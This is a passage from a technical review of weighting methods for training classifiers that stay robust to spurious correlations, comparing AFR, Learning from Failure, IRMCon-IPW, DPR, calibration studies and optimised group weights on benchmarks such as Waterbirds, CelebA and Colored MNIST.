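Most of these settings still beat ERM, but on CelebA the results for γ = 2 and γ = 8 differ by 20 points. Much of the apparent robustness therefore comes from using group labels to decide when to stop training.

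The failure of γ = 1 on Waterbirds is consistent with the cap on the weights. At that setting, no image can weigh more than 2.7 times as much as another of its class, far below the ratio of 19 that inverse group shares require. The cap does not explain the CelebA results, where γ = 2 did better than γ = 4 even though matching inverse group shares takes a γ of at least 2.8, to make a blond man weigh 16.5 times as much as a blond woman. The class factor probably accounts for much of the gain on CelebA, as blond people are only 15% of the data.

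For CivilComments, the search included exponents of 0 and 0.01, which amount to class balancing alone. Readers can therefore learn little about the confidence weights from an AFR result on that data set unless they know which exponent was chosen.

Exponential weights also did little harm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes with no known spurious correlation. AFR without a penalty had a worst-class accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 89.6% for ERM.

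### Other weighting functions

Qiu and colleagues call their choice of an exponential "somewhat arbitrary" and tried two alternatives on Waterbirds, tuning the exponent γ for each. The WGA figures come from those tuned exponents. The middle column instead compares the functions' shapes, using an exponent for each that makes the least confident of the four examples weigh 19 times as much as the most confident.

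| Weight before the class factor | Relative weights at 0.95, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 | WGA, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−γc) | 1, 3.1, 8.4, 19 | 90.4% ± 1.1 |
| (1 − c)^γ | 1, 8, 14, 19 | 89.3% ± 1.9 |
| c^(−γ) | 1, 1.6, 3.2, 19 | 89.1% ± 1.3 |

With three runs each, the results are too close to rank. The functions differ most at the extremes. The second gives almost no weight to examples the model predicts with high confidence, and the third has no upper limit. With an exponent of 1, the third is the inverse of the label's probability given the input, which makes it the closest of the three to a propensity weight, but it did no better than the others.

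### The split and the validation labels

The share of data held out for the second stage had a modest effect.

| First stage : held out | WGA on Waterbirds | WGA on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| 70 : 30 | 89.8% | 84.2% |
| 80 : 20 | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| 90 : 10 | 89.0% | 82.7% |

On Waterbirds, the standard deviation was 2.7 points when a tenth of the data was held out and about 1 point with the other splits. A tenth of the training set contains about six waterbirds on land, and the usual fifth contains about eleven. Qiu and colleagues argue that a held-out set is very unlikely to lack minority examples, but their calculation assumes at least 10,000 training examples and a minority share of 5%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, and its smallest group makes up 1.2% of them.

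AFR needs group labels only for tuning, and apparently very few. On Waterbirds, it achieved nearly its full improvement with labels for 0.5% of the validation set, or five images. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on a group-balanced set, overfitted the same five images and did worse than ERM. AFR also beat DFR on two of the other three benchmarks when labels were scarce, but DFR overtook it on CelebA with more labels.

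Five images are too few to measure WGA well, though. If they are a random sample, they have a little under a 50% chance of including any waterbirds on land. As with JTT, a narrow search range probably explains much of the result. Qiu and colleagues considered exponents from 4 to 20 on Waterbirds, where AFR works well, and turned off early stopping in this experiment because it tended to stop training too soon. Their ranges for other data sets vary from 1–3 on CelebA to at least 100 on MultiNLI.

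### How well any function of confidence can balance the groups

On CelebA, no exponent came close to balancing the groups. At γ = 0, blond men had too little weight, and at γ = 4, blond women had so much weight that accuracy on non-blond women fell. Weights based on the true groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%, compared with 82.0% for AFR.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a better function would help by training a small neural network to produce the weights from the first-stage model's predicted probabilities and the true class. They used the true group labels to train it to give all four groups equal total weight, but it could not do so on CelebA. This suggests that the predictions lack the information needed to balance the groups, and that changing the formula would not help.

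The functions the network learned on Waterbirds and CelebA were close to exponentials in the confidence, and on CelebA the function was higher for the rarer class. Both results support the general form of AFR's weights. On CelebA, however, the slope also differed between the classes, which corresponds to a separate γ for each. Qiu and colleagues kept a single γ because each additional setting makes tuning on a small labelled validation set harder.

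## Weights from a deliberately biased classifier

On CelebA, AFR's first-stage predictions seemed to lack the information needed to balance the groups, possibly because an ordinary network responds to both the class and the spurious attribute. Other methods therefore train the first-stage classifier to rely on the spurious attribute as heavily as possible, then compute weights from the probability the classifier gives to each example's true label. If the classifier used only the attribute, this probability would be p(y | s), the share of examples with attribute value s that have label y.

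### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach for attributes that nobody has recorded. Much of its evidence comes from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which nearly all training images of a digit share one colour. When 99% of the images followed this pattern, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3% on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits, compared with 96.4% after training on uncorrelated data. A network trained to recognise the colour scored 99.97% with the correlation and 100% without it. The correlation did harm only when the spurious attribute was easier to learn than the target.

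The training curves show the same order of learning. The loss on aligned images, which follow the correlation, quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on minority images rose at first and came down only later. Nam and colleagues therefore try to strengthen what a network learns early. They train a biased network with generalised cross-entropy (GCE),

(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability of the true label and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −ln p.

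The gradient of GCE is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true label, so badly predicted examples have less influence. If the true labels of two images have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the true label's logit is about twice as large for the second image as for the first. Under GCE with q = 0.7, a common choice, it is only about a fifth as large. Training therefore keeps improving the network on images it already predicts moderately well and largely ignores the ones that contradict its rule.

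A second network, the one intended for use, trains at the same time. Each example's weight in its loss is

B/(B + D),

where B and D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network on that example. Nam and colleagues call this ratio the relative difficulty. The table follows two invented images through training.

| Stage and image | True-label probability, biased network | True-label probability, second network | Weight |
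|---|---|---|---|
| Start, either image | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Midway, aligned | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Midway, minority | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Late, aligned | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Late, minority | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Midway through training, the minority image has 18 times the weight of the aligned one. Later it has only 6 times the weight, although the biased network's probabilities have not changed, so the weight cannot be an estimate of a fixed propensity. The weight also never exceeds 1, which keeps training stable.

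Learning from Failure raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 50.3% without weights to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead of GCE, accuracy was 49.9%. On CIFAR-10 with corruption type as the spurious attribute, accuracy was 22.7% for ERM, 41.4% for the full method and 25.2% without GCE. The weighting formula had almost no effect by itself, because a network trained with cross-entropy also learns part of the intended task.

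### Dividing by the probability of the label given the attribute

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, replace the relative difficulty with a weight they can derive. The training loss is an average over attribute values, and for each value an average over the classes that occur with it:

Σₛ p(s) Σᵧ p(y | s) L(s, y),

where L(s, y) is the mean loss of the group. The correlation enters through p(y | s), so dividing each example's loss by p(y | s) removes it. These are the attribute-share weights of the earlier comparison, which also balance the classes, unlike Zhou and Zhu's 1/p(s | y).

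Do and colleagues avoid p(s | y) because it is harder to estimate than the probabilities of labels, which a classifier already outputs. Estimating p(s | y) requires a model of how the inputs in a class vary. They sketch such a model, but its density over continuous features shrinks exponentially with the number of features, so its inverse becomes very large.

They also interpret the weight causally. The treatment is the class-defining content of the image, the confounder is the spurious attribute, and the outcome is the label. The propensity score is then the probability of that content given the attribute, and p(y | s) serves as a proxy for it.

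The procedure trains a biased classifier with GCE for a set number of epochs, then weights each example by

w = min(1/p, γ),

where p is the biased classifier's probability for the true label and γ is a clamp on large weights. Do and colleagues then rescale the weights so that the largest possible value is 10. With γ = 200, a confidently predicted aligned image has a weight of only 0.05, so most training steps are tiny. For this reason they sometimes start with equal weights and move gradually to the final ones.

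The clamp does more than prevent division by zero, because GCE distorts the probabilities. A classifier that sees only the attribute would output p(y | s) if it minimised ordinary cross-entropy, but minimising GCE would make its outputs proportional to p(y | s) raised to the power 1/(1 − q). Suppose an attribute value goes with one of two labels 95% of the time. The weight for the rarer label should be 20, but at q = 0.7 the ideal GCE classifier would give that label a probability of about 0.00005, and so a weight of about 18,300. In such cases the clamp sets the weight of the minority examples, and the probability only determines which examples are clamped.

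Do and colleagues also computed weights from the true attribute labels, which can be compared with the estimated ones. Biased CelebA is a subset of CelebA in which nearly all blond people are women and nearly all others are men. The scores are overall test accuracies. On Colored MNIST, 90% of the test images break the correlation.

| Data set | Minority share in training | ERM | True p(y given s) | Biased classifier |
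|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 80.2% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 28.0% | 36.5% | 45.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 34.6% | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 59.3% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| Biased CelebA | 0.5% | 77.4% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Biased CelebA | 5% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 87.4% |

The estimated weights did about as well as the true ones, and 9 points better on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the strongest correlation. A more accurate propensity could not have produced that gain, since the true weights already use the exact group shares. The gain may come from tuning the clamp and training length used for the estimated weights, or from the way these weights vary within groups. Changing the weights gradually may also have helped, as it is among the best settings for the estimated weights on this data set.

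In the same experiments, Learning from Failure was less reliable. On Biased CelebA with a 5% minority share, it scored 80.2%, below ERM's 86.4%. Do and colleagues found that the method's biased network can collapse if it lacks batch-normalisation layers. The loss jumps into the hundreds and never recovers, and aligned images then get weights close to 1. They suspect this explains why published results for the method on Colored MNIST range from 52.5% to 91.4% at the same minority share.

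### The clamp and the length of biased training

The best clamp and number of epochs varied widely between data sets. The last column below gives the ratio of minority to aligned weights under the exact formula, assuming minority images are spread evenly over the other attribute values.

| Data set | Minority share | Epochs of biased training | Best clamp | Ratio under 1/p(y given s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
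| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 10 | 200 | 1,791 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 10 | 100 | 891 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 1–2 | 20 | 171 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 100–160 | 2,000–5,000 | 1,791 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 60–160 | 1,000–5,000 | 891 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 20 | 500–5,000 | 171 |
| Biased CelebA | 0.5% | 160 | 500 | 199 |
| Biased CelebA | 1% | 160 | 500 | 99 |
| Biased CelebA | 5% | 160 | 500 | 19 |

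Do and colleagues present the Colored MNIST results as confirming their theory. Because 99.5% of the images are aligned and 0.5% are minority images, they expect a minority image to need about 200 times the weight of an aligned one (0.995/0.005). In a search over clamp values from 50 to a million, 200 gave the highest accuracy on minority images.

When minority images make up 0.5% of the data, a weight ratio of 200 matches the formula only if there are two classes. With ten, the 0.5% is split over nine other colours, so p(y | s) for a minority image is about 0.0006 and its inverse is about 1,800. A ratio of 200 gives minority images half the total weight, while making digit and colour independent would give them 90%. The best clamp on Colored MNIST is therefore about a ninth of what the derivation implies, although the exact weights scored only 0.6 points higher. Higher clamps may have done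 worse because they let a few images with very low probabilities dominate the loss. On Biased CelebA, which has two classes, the best clamp was above the exact ratio at every minority share.

The length of biased training matters because the classifier eventually also learns the class. On Colored MNIST with a 1% minority share, Do and colleagues tried 2 to 80 epochs. Accuracy on minority images rose as they shortened the training, but they warn that fewer than 10 epochs may leave the classifier too poorly trained. With a 5% share, the biased classifier reached about 90% test accuracy after 10 epochs, which explains why one or two epochs worked best there. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with shares of 0.5% and 1%, the biased classifier's test accuracy hardly improved over 160 epochs, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped.

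Both settings depend on the strength of the correlation, which nobody knows in advance when the attribute isn't recorded. Do and colleagues list this as a limitation. Raising the clamp also steadily lowered accuracy on aligned images.

### Weighting, sampling or adjusting the output

The same weights can multiply the loss or set how often training draws each example. Using the true attribute labels, Do and colleagues compared these two options and bias balancing, an earlier method that uses p(y | s) without weighting. Bias balancing adds ln p(y | s) to the classifier's output for each class during training and omits it at test time. The network is then less likely to learn the correlation, because the added term already accounts for it. The table gives results for a 0.5% minority share.

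| Use of the true p(y given s) | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Biased CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sampling | 96.2% | 31.0% | 78.5% |
| Weighted loss | 96.2% | 36.5% | 86.5% |
| Adjusted output | 97.4% | 45.5% | 87.7% |

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, sampling did well early in training and then declined, which Do and colleagues attribute to showing the network the same few minority images repeatedly. Adjusting the output was best on all three data sets. When the probabilities came from the biased classifier instead, it still beat the weighted loss on Colored MNIST (96.9% to 95.6%) but lost on Corrupted CIFAR-10 (38.4% to 45.8%). The gaps between these methods are often larger than those between true and estimated weights, so a comparison of estimators has to apply the weights the same way throughout.

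### When the biased classifier also knows the class

*Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2022) objects that the biased classifier can be wrong for two reasons. It may have followed the context, the paper's term for attributes unrelated to the class, or it may not have learned the class well enough. Its output mixes the two effects, so the weights computed from it do too.

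A small calculation shows the effect on Do and colleagues' weights. Suppose two classes are equally common and each has its own background in 95% of its images. Suppose also that the biased classifier has picked up some information about the object, independent of the background within each class. This information favours the true class by 20 to 1 for an easily recognised object, and the wrong class by 20 to 1 for an object that looks like the other class.

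| Image | Weight from background alone | Weight from background and object |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, easily recognised | 20 | 1.95 |
| Aligned, misleading object | 1.05 | 2.05 |

The mixture removes nearly all the extra weight from the minority image and gives the aligned image slightly more weight. A mislabelled image would also gain weight.

Qi and colleagues propose IRMCon, which uses class labels to learn the context separately. It trains a feature extractor to match each image with an altered copy of itself and to distinguish it from other images of the same class. Knowing the class does not help with this task because all the candidates share it.

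This alone does not remove class information from the features, so the full method, IRMCon-IPW, adds an invariance constraint. It multiplies all similarities by a number fixed at 1 and penalises the gradient of each class's loss with respect to that number. The penalty is zero only if a small change in scale would not reduce any class's loss, which encourages features that work equally well in every class. A biased classifier then learns to predict the label from these context features with GCE, and its loss replaces B in the relative-difficulty formula of Nam and colleagues.

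The weighting formula stays the same, so the results compare two estimates of the context:

| Data set | Aligned share | ERM | Learning from Failure | IRMCon-IPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.9% | 20.4% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 42.9% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 59.2% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 92.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.7% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
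| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 39.9% | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| Biased Action Recognition | 99% | 52.9% | 48.1% | 55.3% |
| Biased Action Recognition | 95% | 65.2% | 60.6% | 67.9% |

Biased Action Recognition contains photographs of six activities, such as climbing and diving, that each have a usual setting. On this dataset, the original weights did worse than ERM and the new weights did better. Across the table, the new weights scored 2.5 to 9.9 points higher than the original ones. On Colored MNIST, the original weights already provided most of the gain over ERM, except at 95%, where they added only 1.1 points and the new weights added 6.5.

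Qi and colleagues also trained on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour and digit were uncorrelated. The original weights lowered accuracy well below ERM's, while IRMCon-IPW roughly matched ERM. This matters in practice because someone without attribute labels may not know whether there is a correlation to remove.

However, when 99.9% of a class has one colour, a training batch may contain no other colours, so the extractor cannot learn to tell colours apart. Qi and colleagues therefore still use the biased model from Learning from Failure to select more balanced batches. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, matching altered copies teaches the extractor to ignore the kind of corruption it should detect, so they add the biased classification loss to its training. They also chose models using a fifth of the uncorrelated test set, which a user without attribute labels would not have.

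The constraint can also fail. In Biased Action Recognition, pools appear almost only with diving. This failure of overlap means that the context is not independent of the class, and some features that IRMCon extracts mix the two. Qi and colleagues conclude that such cases need outside knowledge.

Researchers still use both approaches. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) ranks the images in each class by a biased classifier's probability for the true label, then looks for spurious concepts in the highest-ranked ones. The method in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) trains its new classifier without the original classifier's predictions. It draws half of each batch from a presumed minority group according to estimated weights, and the other half uniformly from the majority.

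### Sampling by the probability of disagreement

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a GCE-trained classifier but derives a different weight. Its method, DPR, divides the training set into only two groups, aligned and minority, each covering all classes. It aims to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses.

Without group labels this larger loss is unknown, so Han and colleagues impose a condition: the minority group must have the higher loss. The objective then equals

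(1/n) Σ (mᵢ/π) Lᵢ,

where mᵢ is 1 for a minority example and 0 for an aligned one, and π is the minority share. They replace mᵢ with 1 − p, the probability that the biased classifier's prediction disagrees with the label, and draw each example with a probability proportional to 1 − p.

This is not inverse propensity weighting, because if the biased classifier identified the groups perfectly, aligned examples would get no weight, whereas inverse propensities would give weight to both groups. In practice, the little disagreement that remains on aligned examples keeps them in the sample. The next table compares the three formulas for the same biased classifier, with each weight divided by its value at a probability of 0.99. The relative-difficulty column assumes that the second network's loss is 0.5.

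| Probability of true label | 1/p, clamped at 200 | Disagreement, 1 − p | Relative difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 42 |
| 0.001 | 198 | 100 | 47 |

Inverse probability separates the worst-predicted examples from the rest. Disagreement gives similar weights to examples with probabilities below about 0.5, but is very sensitive to changes in probability near 1. Suppose that 0.5% of the examples are in the minority group and have a disagreement close to 1. Minority examples then make up a third of the draws if aligned examples have a probability of 0.99, and 83% if that probability is 0.999. Han and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the classifier's outputs by a temperature before converting them to probabilities.

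The condition on the losses also determines where the second stage should start. Randomly initialised and pretrained networks did not meet it because their losses on the two groups were similar. The biased classifier did, so Han and colleagues continue training from its parameters, as BAM continues from its first-stage network. The sampling probabilities stay fixed, so the method does not check whether the condition still holds later in training.

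The ablation shows how much this starting point matters. Biased FFHQ contains photographs of faces labelled young or old. Gender is the spurious attribute, and minority images make up 0.5% of the training set. The Biased FFHQ column gives accuracy on a test set of only minority images.

| Version | Colored MNIST, 0.5% minority | Biased FFHQ, minority images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.9% | 55.9% |
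| Sampling only | 66.1% | 54.6% |
| Sampling, GCE and augmentation | 66.5% | 55.6% |
| Sampling, starting from the biased model | 89.1% | 57.5% |
| The same, with GCE | 95.9% | 63.4% |
| The same, with GCE and augmentation | 97.5% | 76.8% |

The sampling weights helped only a little on Colored MNIST, and not at all on Biased FFHQ, unless training continued from the biased classifier. On Biased FFHQ, the largest gain, 13.4 points, came from augmentation, which randomly crops, rotates and recolours the images. The final accuracy of 76.8% is 6.2 points above the best competing method in the paper, and accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of aligned and minority images rose from 77.8% to 87.6%. But the ablation provides little evidence that most of these gains came from the weighting formula.

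The gains in these papers are hard to compare because their ERM scores differ widely. At a 0.5% minority share on Colored MNIST, ERM scored 35.3% in Nam et al., 42.9% in Qi et al., 60.9% in Han et al. and 80.2% in Do et al. The four groups used different networks and coloured the images differently.

Han and colleagues also varied the strength of GCE. On Colored MNIST, raising q from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the biased classifier's test accuracy from 26.3% to 16.2% and raised the final model's from 95.5% to 97.7%. On a harder version with seven spurious attributes and a 30% minority share for each, the same change instead raised the biased classifier's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3% and lowered the final model's from 95.3% to 93.8%. The final model was generally more accurate when the biased classifier was less accurate. Changing the temperature between 0.9 and 1.3 moved accuracy by at most 2.5 points,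 and the best value differed between data sets.

Sampling beat weighting in these experiments. On Colored MNIST with a 0.5% minority share, sampling scored 97.5% and weighting 95.0%. Do and colleagues had found no difference between the two on Colored MNIST, and large losses from sampling on other data sets. Augmentation may explain part of the disagreement. Han and colleagues use it on most of their image data sets to make repeated images less alike. Do and colleagues use none on Colored MNIST, and they attribute sampling's poor results to a lack of variety.

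On CelebA and CivilComments, two standard benchmarks, DPR reached worst-group accuracies of 88.9% and 70.9%, compared with 47.7% and 58.6% for ERM. Its mean accuracy was lower than ERM's, at 90.7% compared with 94.9% on CelebA and 82.9% compared with 92.1% on CivilComments.

### Do better probabilities give better weights?

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that labels it gives a probability of 5% are correct 5% of the time. Calibration errors carry over to the inverse weights. If a label's true probability given the attribute is 5% and the classifier outputs 1%, the weight is 100 instead of 20.

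Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, tested whether correcting such errors helps. They prove, for two equally common classes, that once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, further increases make the final classifier agree less often with the true relation between content and label. The theorem does not cover improvements below the threshold, which is higher when the content determines the label more certainly.

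In their experiments, they gave a biased model only part of the input or trained it on very little data. For FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check against evidence, the model received only the claim. For MultiNLI, it used measures of word overlap between the two sentences, the second sentence alone, or the full input with only 2,000 training examples. One of the methods they tested weights each example by 1/p, as Zhang and colleagues had done for sentence pairs.

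The probabilities were corrected in two ways. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by one fitted number, so the predicted label never changes. Dirichlet calibration fits a linear transformation of the log probabilities and can change the prediction. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, on test sets designed so that relying on the shortcut causes errors.

| Biased model and test set | ERM | 1/p, uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet |
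|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only, FEVER-Symmetric 1 | 56.5% | 60.8% | 61.5% | 63.8% |
| Claim only, FEVER-Symmetric 2 | 63.9% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 68.2% |
| Word overlap, HANS | 61.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Second sentence only, surface patterns | 72.6% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 80.8% |
| 2,000 examples, HANS | 61.2% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 68.2% |

Calibration helped in every row, but temperature scaling, which changes only the confidence, added 0.2 to 1.1 points, less in each case than the standard deviation of the uncalibrated result. Dirichlet calibration added up to 3.7 points and reduced the calibration error much more. On FEVER, for example, it cut the error from 7.1 to 1.7 percentage points, while temperature scaling cut it to 6.2. However, Dirichlet calibration also made some biased models more accurate, raising the word-overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so its results do not isolate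 the effect of calibration.

The last row is the most relevant to unrecorded attributes. The biased model's accuracy hardly changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%, but its calibration error fell from 7.4 to 1.5 points, and accuracy on HANS rose by 3.5 points. This is the best evidence in the study that better probabilities give better weights, although Xiong and colleagues stopped training the calibrated versions one epoch early in this setting.

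These biased models were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so the experiments do not cover the distortion that GCE introduces. For an ideal attribute-only classifier with q = 0.7, a temperature of about 3.3 would undo that distortion, but Han and colleagues chose temperatures from 0.6 to 2. A real GCE classifier falls well short of that ideal and has usually learned something about the class, which no temperature can remove.

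Calibration did not consistently improve results on image classification. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a bird or an elephant, but often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. Under their theorem, the more certain the label is, the larger a calibration error must be before it is guaranteed to do harm.

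## Weights chosen by their effect on held-out data

Better calibration can bring estimated propensities closer to the true ones, but even the true propensities may not give the best weights. They make the weighted loss unbiased, but a few examples with large weights can dominate training. When Hill and colleagues weighted the loss by the true groups on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell during training, which they attribute to too much weight on noisy signals from the minority. An alternative is to choose the weights by how well the resulting model performs on held-out data.

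### Why the true shares can overcorrect

*Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) derives the best weights for a linear regression with two groups. The outcome depends on d features in the same way in both groups, but the groups have different intercepts, a₁ and a₀. The features carry no information about the group, and the noise has variance σ². Group 1 makes up a share p_tr of the n training examples and a share p_te of the target population.

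The analyst chooses p, the share of the total weight that goes to group 1. Each example in group 1 then gets weight p/p_tr, and each example in the other group gets weight (1 − p)/(1 − p_tr). Setting p = p_te gives the oracle weights, and setting p = p_tr leaves the data unweighted.

For large n, the expected squared error on the target population is roughly σ² plus a bias term and a variance term. The bias term is

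[p_te(1 − p)² + (1 − p_te)p²](a₁ − a₀)²,

and the variance term is

σ² [p²/p_tr + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_tr)] (d + 1)/n.

The model has only one intercept, which settles near pa₁ + (1 − p)a₀. It therefore misses group 1 by a fraction 1 − p of the gap and the other group by a fraction p. The bias term averages the squares of these misses and is smallest at p = p_te. The variance term equals σ²(d + 1) divided by the effective sample size, so it is smallest when all weights are equal, at p = p_tr. The sum of the two is smallest at

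p* = (p_te + η p_tr)/(1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / (n(a₁ − a₀)² p_tr(1 − p_tr)).

The best weight share is a weighted average of the target share and the training share, where η is the relative weight of the training share. The value of η grows with the noise and the number of features, and shrinks as the amount of data and the gap between the groups increase.

Suppose group 1 makes up 5% of the training data and half of the target population, and there are 100 features, unit noise and a unit gap. With 1,000 examples, η is 2.13 and p* is 0.19, while with 10,000 examples, η is 0.21 and p* is 0.42. The table gives the sum of the bias and variance terms.

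| Weight share p | Weight of a minority example relative to a majority one | Loss at n = 1,000 | Loss at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no weighting) | 1 | 0.554 | 0.463 |
| 0.19 | 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.358 |
| 0.42 | 13.8 | 0.650 | 0.296 |
| 0.50 (oracle weights) | 19 | 0.782 | 0.303 |

The oracle weights are nearly optimal with 10,000 examples, but with 1,000 the formula gives them a higher loss than no weighting, as it does whenever η exceeds 1. The losses at n = 1,000 are rough estimates because the formula is a large-sample approximation and the rare group has only 50 examples for a model with 101 coefficients.

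These weights minimise the average loss over the target population, not the loss of the worst group. In the same example, the best share for the worst group is 0.35 with 1,000 examples and the full 0.5 with 10,000, so a worst-group objective requires less shrinkage. It can even require more than the full correction, as in the formula of Stromberg and colleagues when data are scarce. They saw the same tendency in CelebA portraits labelled for straight hair, which 21% of the people have. The best weight on the rarer class grew as they used fewer portraits for retraining. Whether the weights should correct less or more than fully therefore depends on the objective and the model.

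The regression also differs from the benchmarks in that its model cannot infer an example's group from the input, whereas an image classifier can use the background. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) extend the argument to smooth convex losses with a strongly convex penalty, which covers penalised logistic regression on a network's last layer. They derive an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself, and the share that minimises the bound is again an average of the target and training shares. If both groups pull the model in the same direction at the target optimum, the bound is lowest without weighting. The bound's constants are usually unknown, so Asiaee and Aryan suggest trying mixtures of the two shares in steps of 0.1 and choosing one by cross-validation.

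### Tuning one weight per group

With more than two groups, such a grid soon becomes large. Holstege and colleagues instead adjust all the group weights by gradient descent, in an optimisation with two levels:

1. Hold out a validation set, and start from the standard weights.
2. Fit the last layer of the network to the remaining data with the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the validation set, weighted to represent the target population, and its gradient with respect to the group weights.
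4. Shift the group weights in the direction that lowers this loss, and rescale them to sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 or 200 rounds, and keep the weights with the lowest validation loss.

The gradient in step 3 depends on how the fitted parameters θ̂ change with the weights p. At θ̂ the gradient of the training loss L is zero, and it has to stay zero when the weights change. Differentiating this condition gives

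dθ̂/dp = −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂θ∂p,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. For a last layer, inverting this matrix is affordable.

The procedure still uses the oracle weights, but now applies them to the validation loss. A noisy loss does less harm there because the outer level tunes only a few numbers (three when there are four groups).

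Holstege and colleagues applied this to five methods, each in a version that retrains only the last layer: group-weighted ERM with oracle weights, subsampling every group to the size of the smallest, DFR, group DRO and JTT. They chose the weights to lower the average loss over equally weighted groups for the first three methods, and the worst group's loss for group DRO and JTT. The table shows the change in points, averaged over five runs. "Mean" is the unweighted average of the group accuracies.

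| Method | Waterbirds, mean | Waterbirds, WGA | CelebA, mean | CelebA, WGA | MultiNLI, mean | MultiNLI, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-weighted ERM | +1.1 | +2.9 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +4.0 |
| Subsampling | +0.8 | +3.6 | +0.1 | −4.3 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| DFR | +0.4 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Group DRO | +1.1 | +4.2 | +1.6 | +4.3 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| JTT | +2.9 | +5.6 | −0.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 | +3.8 |

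Across the 15 combinations, the average gain is 0.6 points in mean accuracy and 1.8 points in WGA. On the measure the weights were meant to improve, 12 of the 15 gains are statistically significant at the 10% level and 8 at the 5% level.

The optimised version of group DRO is group-weighted ERM with weights chosen for the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy is 88.5% on Waterbirds, 89.7% on CelebA and 76.4% on MultiNLI, compared with 82.6%, 85.7% and 72.1% for the oracle weights. This is direct evidence that weights computed from exact group shares are not the best for worst-group accuracy, although the two versions used separately tuned penalties.

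The JTT results are harder to interpret. On CelebA, the optimised weights did not improve WGA even on the validation set, so the search failed to find weights as good as those from JTT's own grid. On Waterbirds the gain is large, at 5.6 points, but the grid for the standard version stopped at a multiplier of 25, whereas Liu and colleagues had chosen 100. Part of the gain may come from not having that limit.

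Two further experiments used group-weighted ERM. On random fractions of CelebA, optimising the weights helped most with about 10% of the data. This fits the theory, in which the disadvantage of oracle weights grows as data become scarcer. With 5% of the data the gain was smaller, probably because the validation set was too small to guide the choice of weights. On Waterbirds, optimising the weights made both accuracies less sensitive to the strength of the penalty on the last layer's parameters. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the optimised weights make up for a badly chosen penalty. In the main comparison they reused the penalty tuned for the standard weights, which may have favoured the standard version.

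The main drawback of these methods is that they need group labels. Group-weighted ERM, subsampling and group DRO need them for all the training data, while DFR and JTT need them only for a validation set.

### Tuning one weight per example

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* proposes GSR, a method that needs no group labels for the training data. It gives each training example its own weight and adjusts the weights to lower the worst group's loss on a small set with group labels.

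GSR first trains a network by ERM on 90% of the training set. It then freezes every layer except the last and fits that layer to the other 10% with a weighted loss. GSR also splits the usual validation set, which has group labels, into two halves. It uses one half, the target set, to guide the weights and the other to choose the settings and the stopping point. Using the same images for both purposes led to overfitting on CelebA.

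To update the weights, GSR uses influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The influence of example i on the loss of a target group is

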